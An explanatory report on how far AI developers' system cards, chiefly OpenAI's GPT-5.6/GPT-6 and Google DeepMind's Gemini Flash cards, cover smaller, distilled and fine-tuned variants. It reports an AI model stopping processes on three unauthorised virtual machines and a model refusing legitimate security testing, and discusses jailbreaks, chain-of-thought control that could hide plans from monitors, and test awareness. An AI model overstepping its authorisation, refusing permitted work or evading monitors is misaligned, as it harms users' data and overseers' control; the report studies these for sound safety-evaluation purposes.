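# Do System Cards for Flagship AI Models Cover Their Smaller, Distilled and Fine-Tuned Versions?

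## What a system card is and how variants are made

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports the safety tests it ran on a model, the risks it found and the protections it put in place before release. Some developers call it a model card. It usually focuses on a flagship, the most capable model in a family at the time of release. Most families also include cheaper, faster models with names such as "mini", "flash" or "nano", which are used for much of the everyday work.

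A company that wants to sort a few million customer e-mails might pick GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), a tenth of the price of the larger Terra. OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, lists prices, rate limits and supported tools, but it has no safety results and no link to any. The company would have to search separately to find OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Luna, Terra and the flagship, Sol. Some of its tables have a column for Luna, but OpenAI ran other tests only on Sol, including a simulation of how often the model would break content rules in real conversations.

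Sometimes the title of a variant's safety document shows that it depends on the flagship's system card. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 with a safety document titled *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra being the flagship. Terra is cheap, at $1 per million input tokens. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI nonetheless places it at the higher of its two danger levels for cybersecurity and serves it with the protections it built for Astra.

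A variant is any model that derives from a flagship or belongs to the same family, such as a smaller, distilled, specialised or fine-tuned version. A reference model is the tested model whose results support a claim about another model. Inheritance means using those results as evidence about a variant without repeating the tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, and OpenAI did not rerun the evaluations. This is a mild case because the "pro" version is the same model on a setting that uses more computation for each answer.

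### What a system card contains

System cards developed from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one-to-two-page record with nine sections, including an entry for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) widened the subject to the dangers of a general-purpose model and the measures against them, both in the model and in the product around it. System cards have since become much longer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

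System cards today usually contain a summary of the risk ratings, a short passage on training data and a long series of test results. There are three kinds of test results, which can support different conclusions.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as troubleshoot a laboratory protocol or find a software flaw. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are "High" and "Critical", and Google calls its own Critical Capability Levels. For biology, OpenAI defined High as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. A capability score depends on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out, so in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI plots scores across different amounts of reasoning effort instead of reporting a single number.

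Behavioural evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it produces forbidden content, complies with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass its refusals), or follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page. The result is a rate over a particular set of prompts. OpenAI tests the model alone for forbidden content, without the filters used in deployment, to measure the model's own behaviour.

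A model's capability, such as how much it knows, and its behaviour, such as whether it guesses when unsure, can change in different directions, even within one test. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, OpenAI found that accuracy fell with model size, as expected, from 0.55 for gpt-5-thinking to 0.22 for the mini version and 0.11 for the nano version. But the rate of false answers was highest for the large model, at 0.40, compared with 0.26 for mini and 0.31 for nano. The small models probably gave fewer false answers because they left more than half of the questions unanswered, while the large model left only about 5 per cent unanswered.

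Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model, including classifiers that block unsafe output, systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and limits on who gets access. Testers attack these protections together and record what gets through. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. The results of such tests apply to a model as deployed with its safeguards, not to its weights alone. OpenAI says it serves Sol and Terra with new activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal state as it generates text, but it does not list Luna. A test of those classifiers on Sol is no evidence about Luna unless Luna has them too.

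The newest system cards cover capabilities and safeguards separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a heading for each, and a separate page for a behavioural test of deception.

### How a variant comes about

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training reinforces those that score well. Much of the safety training happens during post-training. A variant can branch off from the flagship before, during or after this stage, and how much the two models have in common depends on when that happens.

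The simplest way to make a variant is to train a smaller model separately, with its own weights from the start. The developer may use the same data and safety training as for the flagship, but the smaller model won't necessarily learn the same things from them.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its classic form. A network that classifies images computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

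$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities of wrong answers become visible. These carry information: a network that gives a picture of a car a slight chance of being a lorry, and a far slighter one of being a carrot, has learned something about which things are alike. The student's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has one term for the correct labels and one for the teacher:

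$$L = \alpha\, H\big(y,\, q(1)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(T)\,\|\,q(T)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $q$ the student's probabilities and $p$ the teacher's. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the correct answer a low probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the labels and the teacher, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the labels. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the teacher term's gradients, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues also wrote the teacher term as a cross-entropy. *EA-KD* (2023) uses KL instead, which differs only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so training is the same.

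Their experiments on handwritten digits suggest how much a student can learn from its teacher. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on its own made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. The student at first got 133 of the 1,010 test threes wrong, but after they raised a single value, its bias towards answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of them. They chose that correction using the test data, which inflates the figure, and recognising digits is very different from handling language. Still, the student learned to recognise threes from the teacher's outputs without having any in its own training set, so the topics in a student's training data are not a safe guide to what it can do.

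Developers often distil language models in a simpler way. The teacher writes answers to a large number of prompts, and the student trains on that text as it would on text by people. In the formula, the KL term drops out and the teacher's words replace the labels. The developer needs no access to the teacher's probabilities or weights. This also means that a distilled model can derive from two models, the teacher and the model whose weights the student started from, and a card for the teacher would then cover only one of them. For example, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the distilled models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also fall under the licence terms of their original base models.

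A developer can also continue post-training a finished model to correct a fault or improve a skill. This leaves the model's size and architecture unchanged, and probably most of its knowledge, but the training is meant to change the behaviour that behavioural tests measure. Further training for one field produces a specialised version. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers one for the life sciences and includes evaluations in medicinal chemistry and genomics and a section on trust-based access. A specialised version may be stronger than the general model in the field where the danger lies, and the developer may rely on choosing its users rather than on refusals.

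In customer fine-tuning, the customer supplies the training material, usually through a paid interface. There are several forms:

- In supervised fine-tuning the customer uploads prompts together with the answers it wants, and training makes those answers more probable.
- Preference-based fine-tuning works on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The customer marks the better one, and training raises its probability relative to the other.
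- For reinforcement fine-tuning the customer provides prompts and a grader, a program or another model that scores whatever the model produces. A developer that screens uploads for harmful answers has none to read here, because the model writes them during training.

Any of these can change all the weights or only add to them. A full update adjusts every number in a weight matrix $W$. A low-rank update keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4 per cent. This reduces cost and storage, but the size of the saving doesn't indicate how much the model's behaviour changes.

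Customers can fine-tune only some models (OpenAI lists fine-tuning as "Not supported" for GPT-5.6 Luna). The system card published at a model's release cannot include tests of a customer's fine-tuned version, because that version does not exist yet.

The table sets out what may change on each route.

| Route | Weights | Size | Training data | Safety training | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
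| Smaller sibling | New | Smaller | Same sources or another mix | A separate run, perhaps with another method | The developer's choice for each model |
| Distillation | New, or those of another model after further training | Usually smaller | Includes the teacher's outputs | Partly by way of the teacher's answers; a separate run may or may not follow | The developer's choice for each model |
| Further post-training | Altered | Same | New post-training data | Revised or extended | Usually the same, sometimes with new settings |
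| Specialised version | Altered | Usually same | More material from one field | Possibly looser within that field | Often different, for example vetted users only |
| Customer fine-tuning | Altered, or a low-rank addition | Same | The customer's own | Seldom any new training; the old may weaken | The developer's, if the model stays on its interface; otherwise up to the customer |

### What developers disclose about the route

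Outsiders can rarely tell which row of the table applies. The training section of the GPT-5.6 card describes the family as a whole and does not explain how OpenAI made Terra and Luna. For the next generation, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says only that OpenAI trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", which could mean separate training, distillation or a mixture. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's size and training method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing both competition and safety.

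A smaller model can have public documentation that the flagship seems to lack. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's public summary of Luna's training data, notes that no equivalent seems to be available for the larger models, Sol and Terra.

Models with downloadable weights are not much better in this respect. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in January 2026. All but two had some form of model card, and about three quarters had fields on safety. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether another model had shaped theirs through distillation, synthetic data or AI feedback. Users therefore cannot tell whether the way a model refuses requests comes from its developer's training or from another developer's model.

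A smaller model is therefore not necessarily distilled, and a name like "mini" describes a model's price and speed, not which model it was derived from. One name can also refer to more than one model. From August 6, 2026, ChatGPT users on the Plus and Pro plans had an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the July version. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two versions by month. OpenAI also published an update document for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

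A developer has a test result for model A, the reference model, at a given reasoning effort and with given safeguards on or off. The question is what that result shows about model B, the variant, before anyone runs the same test on it. For a dangerous capability, the useful claim is that B is no more capable than A, so A's score is an upper bound for B's. For behaviour, it is that B does the harmful thing no more often than A does. For safeguards, it is that B has the same protection as A, and that this protection works as reliably on B's output as on A's. Each claim can be false even if the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

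## Cards that test the smaller models directly

A developer can report tests of a small model either in one card for the whole family, with each member's results side by side, or in a separate card, often an addendum to the flagship's. In both cases, at least some of the results come from the model the customer will use. But the small model rarely gets every test that the flagship gets, so a reader has to check the coverage test by test.

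### One card for a family

OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 covered several models but put the standard safety results for the smaller ones in an appendix. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, Terra and Luna have columns next to Sol in many of the main tables. But a family card helps only with the models the developer includes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

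The table below shows which models went through the main tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. "Yes" includes tests that OpenAI reports for the family as a whole. "No" means OpenAI reports the test only for other models, and "unclear" means the card is ambiguous.

| Evaluation | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, in text and with images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding damage to a user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
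| Asking before risky actions on a computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known prompt-injection attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| HealthBench (quality and safety of health answers) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long conversations about mental health and self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual errors of the kind users had flagged | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
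| Deployment simulation, ChatGPT and internal coding | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | Yes | No | No |
| Control over the chain of thought | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning about how it will be graded | Yes | No | No |
| Biology: four tests for the High level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology: three tests for the Critical level | Yes | No | No |
| Biology: outside tests by SecureBio | Yes | No | No |
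| Cybersecurity: two tests for the High level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity: three further exploit benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity: long attacks on real software, for the Critical level | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Cybersecurity: outside tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Self-improvement: debugging and model-training tasks | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
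| Self-improvement: outside tests by METR | Yes | No | No |
| Sabotage and scheming: outside tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal of dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Risk ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Terra and Luna went through most of the tests that a developer can run automatically on a fixed set of prompts or tasks. The tests not run on them tend to be newer or longer, or to need outside experts. All five outside organisations that examined capabilities or alignment worked on Sol: SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit; Irregular, a security company; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; and the research groups METR and Apollo Research. SecureBio had unusually deep access, with the biological content filters switched off, and concluded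 that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The card has no outside judgement of that kind on Terra or Luna.

The deployment simulation is probably the missing test that matters most to an ordinary customer. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, removes the last answer and has Sol write a new one. An automatic grader then labels the new answers. OpenAI does the same with GPT-5.5, so that flaws in the method affect both models alike. To check the method, it compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with real ones, and the estimated rates of forbidden content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. For Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. OpenAI said it was still extending the technique and had evaluated only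 Sol for this card.

The forbidden-content scores, which exist for all three models, measure performance on difficult prompts, not how often users will get a bad answer. OpenAI built that test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The frequency of bad answers matters most for a cheap model that handles a lot of traffic. OpenAI published no forecast rate for Luna, but at Sol's forecast rate, a billion turns would include about 86,000 that break the harassment policy.

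A second simulation used coding sessions from inside OpenAI. Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rate was low. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running there and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts partly explains this tendency. In the card's introduction, OpenAI attributes the tendency to "GPT-5.6", but it ran the simulation on Sol alone. Luna is also available in Codex. The card includes a related result for Luna, on whether it overwrites data during a task, but no estimate of how often it exceeds its instructions.

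Two more tests concern the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. One measures whether a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading that text, and OpenAI ran it only on Sol. The other measures whether a model can control the text when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that does this well might be able to hide its plans from a monitor. OpenAI reported results on this test for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. At a length of about 5,000 tokens, Sol followed such instructions in 1.3 per cent of cases, against 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, while Terra's control stayed low, as in earlier models. Sol's result would therefore have been a poor guide to Terra's.

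The smaller models also get less coverage at the highest danger level, Critical. OpenAI uses three biological design tasks to look for Critical ability: predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, picking out proteins that bind to a target, and designing DNA sequences. Sol is the only new model in the results tables, yet OpenAI concludes that none of the three models is Critical. For cybersecurity, OpenAI explains that it extends Sol's result to the other two models because they are smaller and weaker on easier tests. The card is a little unclear about Terra. According to its introduction, neither Sol nor Terra could carry out an autonomous attack on a hardened target, but the detailed account of the long attack test mentions only Sol.

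### The same High rating, with different safeguards

OpenAI rates Sol, Terra and Luna High in biology and chemistry, High in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. It says this is the first time that smaller and faster members of a family have received a High rating in any category.

The biology rating comes from four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with a threshold based on how human experts performed. All the models passed the 350-question virology test, where the threshold is 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. They all fell short of the 54 per cent threshold on open-ended questions about published protocols. OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold but notes that two may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. It treats the rating as a precaution, which studies with people in laboratories might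 still change. The written results for each test give a score only for the best of the new models, usually Sol, so they do not show by what margin Luna qualifies.

The small models' cybersecurity rating is easier to explain. OpenAI used 63 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string, and all three models passed the High threshold. Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Terra scored above both. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as High. OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), also described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. A small model in a new generation can match or nearly match last year's flagship, so developers have to judge its danger against a fixed threshold instead of its rank in its own family.

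OpenAI's claim that this is a first is hard to test because OpenAI does not define "smaller and faster members". The cybersecurity chapter names three earlier models rated High: GPT-5.3-Codex and the Thinking versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. None of them is a smaller member of its family. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast everyday model with its own card from May 2026, is harder to classify. If OpenAI had rated it High, the claim would be true only if an "Instant" model doesn't count as a smaller and faster member of its family.

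The three models have the same rating but share only some safeguards. Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which OpenAI trains and tunes separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models. OpenAI therefore could not just copy Sol's classifier to Luna. Luna instead has an updated version of the topic classifiers that OpenAI used with GPT-5.5. On all three models, a flagged conversation goes to a second model, which decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities, but it gives no separate reason for leaving the activation classifiers off Luna.

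This makes one of the main safeguard results hard to interpret. On a set of difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI does not break these figures down by model. The system's first stage differs between Sol and Luna, so Luna's version may catch fewer cases, or about as many.

It is also unclear from the accounts of outside testing whether the testers attacked Sol alone or all three models. Four private companies tried for more than a month to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute found some for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the reported attacks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

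### What updates and addenda repeat

OpenAI's August 2026 update to the family covers the new ChatGPT version of Sol and a new version of Luna, which is apparently the default model on the Free and Go plans. The July versions of both models stayed in use in Codex, so the right document for Luna depends on where a person uses it.

OpenAI repeated the tests of forbidden content, images, mental-health conversations, jailbreaks, health answers and factual errors for both new versions. It also reassessed biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and kept the July ratings. It added a test of behaviour towards teenagers, with categories such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. But the update omits the July card's alignment chapter, which contained the deployment simulations of misbehaviour and the chain-of-thought tests. It refers readers to the July card for the safeguards. The prompt-injection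 table has a column for Sol but not for Luna, although OpenAI writes beneath it that both models perform about as well as their predecessors.

OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which is how most people use the models in ChatGPT, and the capability tests at the highest. This makes sense because a safety score should reflect ordinary use and a capability score should come close to the model's limit. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, so it is hard to tell from two cards whether Luna itself changed between July and August.

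The direct tests produced two results that a customer moving from the previous ChatGPT model would want to know about. On images linked to extremism, Luna's safe-answer score was 0.930, against 0.982 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI considers the evidence for a real decline weak. Sol got clearly worse on the adversarial self-harm conversations. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. A card with only the July results would have omitted both findings.

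By November 2026, OpenAI's index of safety publications, *Deployment safety*, listed an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, an October 29 addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card, and the addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. A GPT-6 Luna user may therefore need to read the original card and two later documents, and work out which version of the model each result describes.

An addendum also depends on its parent document, which can change. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3 and revised its alignment section six days later. In the revision, OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had built after training and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who relies on the Astra card to understand GPT-6.1 Terra should use the revised version. OpenAI also updated the GPT-5.6 card after publication, adding results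 on August 3 from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks on other models.

### Specialised versions

A specialised version usually gets extensive tests in its own field and few elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes a life sciences model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further and offered to vetted scientists, research institutes and government partners. The card reports tests of medicinal chemistry, genomics, applied research, laboratory work and dangerous biological ability. It omits results outside biology because, according to OpenAI, the model's other abilities are comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and it received the same safety training.

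The omission is reasonable for a chemistry team with no interest in, say, the model's hacking ability. But the same safety training does not guarantee the same behaviour after additional training in biology, and the card has no figures outside biology to support the comparison. The successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, has an addendum instead of a full card, so its readers depend even more on the parent document.

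OpenAI sometimes deliberately changes a model's behaviour for cybersecurity work. In August 2026 it offered security professionals two levels of access through its Daybreak programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the first level, Daybreak Blue, gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters around it. The second, Daybreak Red, gives them a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Sol still refuses some legitimate work even without the filters, such as testing the defences of live systems. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to perform better on certain tasks.

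eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of a set of higher-risk security requests, while Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2 per cent. Both models are rated High but not Critical for cybersecurity, so the rating gives almost no indication of how willing each model is to help. Sol's refusal scores would be badly misleading if applied to the specialised version, for which OpenAI relies on controlling access rather than on refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's later model for the same field, is listed in the November index with its own system card.

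### A small model with a lower rating

Anthropic gave its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a separate system card in October 2025. It released the model under AI Safety Level 2, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month earlier, was under the stricter Level 3. Level 3 adds protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A separate rating lets the developer protect a less dangerous model more lightly. The rating needs good evidence about the small model, because rating it too low would leave it without safeguards it needs.

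Separate cards also vary in thoroughness between developers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), called OpenAI's card a light read and wrote that it lacks many things found in Anthropic's cards. He was comparing the two companies' cards in general, not their coverage of small models, but a small model's card will usually follow the format of its developer's flagship card.

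### The case for testing small models less

Full testing is expensive, and some of it relies on people with little time to spare. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran days-long attacks on real software, worked with several outside organisations and searched for jailbreaks on a very large scale. Repeating these tests for Terra and Luna could have delayed the release or left less time for Sol, the model most likely to be dangerous. If a cheap test shows that Luna is well below Sol in hacking ability, a long and costly one may reveal little more. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on testing the strongest model.

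This argument works best for dangerous capabilities, and only where results on enough of the same tests show that the small model is weaker. It is much less convincing for behaviour, because a model does not have to be highly capable to delete the wrong files or give harmful advice to someone in distress, and these failures add up across many users. The argument also does not apply to safeguards that differ between models, as they do between Sol and Luna.

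The effort required is also a weak excuse for some of the gaps in the GPT-5.6 card. The chain-of-thought control test runs automatically, and OpenAI had already set it up for two models. If OpenAI tested Luna's configuration, it could have broken down the monitoring results by model with little or no new research; if it didn't, it could have said so in a sentence. Simulating ordinary conversations with Luna would take more work, but the test uses an automatic grader and conversations that OpenAI already has, and it would measure how often a model used by a very large number of people gives harmful answers.

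## Cards that rely on tests of another model

OpenAI applied Sol's result on long cyberattacks to Terra and Luna without repeating the test on them. Google does the same much more broadly with its Gemini models. The Gemini 3 family includes cheaper models called Flash and even cheaper ones called Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a model card for each, but in most of these cards the assessment of severe risks is a short passage that relies on tests of another model.

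The series began with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google had already tested the flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, and found that it "did not reach" any Critical Capability Level (CCL). It argued that Flash is "less capable" than Pro, that Pro's results make Flash "unlikely" to reach any CCL, and that Flash was therefore acceptable to release. The conclusion that Flash is unlikely to reach a CCL is weaker than the finding that Pro did not reach one.

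Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the general rule. A new frontier model gets a full set of "early warning evaluations" for its first release. A later version gets another risk assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a "material increase in performance". Google checks for these with general capability tests, including automated benchmarks, on skills such as coding, reasoning and languages. The results indicate whether the version also needs the early warning evaluations. Google's account of the process gives no figure for how large an increase must be to count as material.

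Google used similar reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro itself. It ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests on an earlier, similar version of the model. It then judged that the final version had no material change in capability, and ran limited extra tests as a precaution. The CBRN result that Flash inherited from Pro is therefore partly based on tests of that earlier version.

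### Seven small models and three reference models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) repeats the "less capable" argument with a newer reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, a setting for more extensive reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from May, no longer claims that the small model is weaker than 3.1 Pro, only that it has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), both from July, use almost the same sentence.

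In August, Google gave one of the small models its own full assessment and reported the results in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A month later, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) used that model as its reference. The table leaves out the image and audio versions, which have separate entries in Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*.

| Model | Date of card | "Based on" | Reference model for severe risks | Stated reason | Extra test reported |
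|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | 3 Pro | Less capable | None |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Less capable | None |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro | No material increase | Cybersecurity |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | No material increase | Cybersecurity |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro | No material increase | None |
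| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | None: full assessment of its own | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 3.7 Flash | No material increase | None |

Google often compares a variant with a model other than the one it derives from. For example, Google built 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash but relied on the tests of 3.1 Pro. This makes sense because an upper bound has to come from a strong model that Google has tested, whether or not it is the closest relative. The practice also keeps immaterial increases from adding up unnoticed to a material one, which could have happened if Google had compared 3.6 Flash only with 3.5 Flash, and 3.5 Flash only with 3 Flash.

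### From "less capable" to "no material increase"

The two arguments need different evidence. Let $c_A$ be the reference model's ability in one domain, $c_B$ the variant's, and $T$ the critical level. If the variant is less capable in that domain, then

$$c_B \le c_A < T$$

and the variant is below the critical level however close the reference model is to it. "No material increase" allows the variant a small lead, $\delta$, over the reference model:

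$$c_B \le c_A + \delta$$

The variant is then certain to be below the critical level only if $c_A + \delta < T$, meaning that the reference model's distance from the threshold is greater than the largest increase Google would call immaterial. None of the Flash cards gives a figure for either.

Google's newer argument, used in the cards for 3.6 Flash and later models, is better in one respect because it limits the comparison to the domains in its safety framework. The older wording, "less capable", describes general ability, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field.

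Google does not explain in the cards why it changed the argument. The old argument had probably become hard to defend, since 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks in 3.5 Flash's own card. Google also had no newer Pro model to use as a reference. Its next flagship, 3.5 Pro, was still delayed in July (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*).

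The same difficulty could arise with Gemini 4. In November 2026 Google launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a small model for everyday work. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as fast and cost-efficient. Financial Express' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaces 3.8 Flash for free* reports that Hydrogen scored 51 on a general index of ability, against 50 for the heavier Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's results would therefore be a doubtful upper bound for Hydrogen's. Gemini 4 Carbon would be a more natural reference, since Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes it as the company's most powerful model.

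### Why some models got an extra cybersecurity test

Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL as an early warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes this as a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the CCL. The buffer leaves room for the small lead, $\delta$, that the newer argument allows.

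For cybersecurity, 3.1 Pro no longer had this buffer. It was at the alert threshold, though still below the CCL, so Google could not rely on the usual assumption and ran an extra test on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Both cards give the result in a single statement that the model remains below the cybersecurity CCL, without scores or a description of the test.

The card for 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has the same reference model, reports no such test. Google DeepMind gave the same reason for Flash-Lite as for the two Flash models and did not claim that Flash-Lite was weaker than 3.1 Pro at hacking, though it may have considered the test unnecessary for a smaller model.

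The most capable model overall is not always the right upper bound in a particular domain. Google called 3.1 Pro with Deep Think its most generally capable model and used it as the reference for 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the cybersecurity tests, however, Google DeepMind found that 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, after accounting for the cost of the extra computation. Google tested both settings, so it did not miss the stronger result.

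### What the assessment of 3.7 Flash found

Google assessed 3.7 Flash under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The assessment covered the CCLs and a separate set of thresholds called tracked capability levels. The model reached none of these levels, but it reached the alert thresholds for CBRN and cybersecurity.

For the CBRN assessment, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model in two scenarios. Google DeepMind found a modest gain over what is available on the web. It placed the model at the alert threshold because some of the experts obtained accurate and usable information for the whole course of both scenarios. It kept the model below the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering matters because Google's 2025 report defined this CCL in terms of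 attackers with low to medium resources, who may have no expert to help them.

The cybersecurity entry is much shorter. Google states that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that it continues to apply safeguards. In the remaining domains the results were lower:

- In studies with people, 3.7 Flash had some influence on beliefs and behaviour, but not enough to reach the alert threshold for harmful manipulation.
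- It could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help.
- It was about as good as 3.1 Pro at acting without detection and better at understanding its own situation. It could tell when it was in a test, although it could not get round the test's restrictions.

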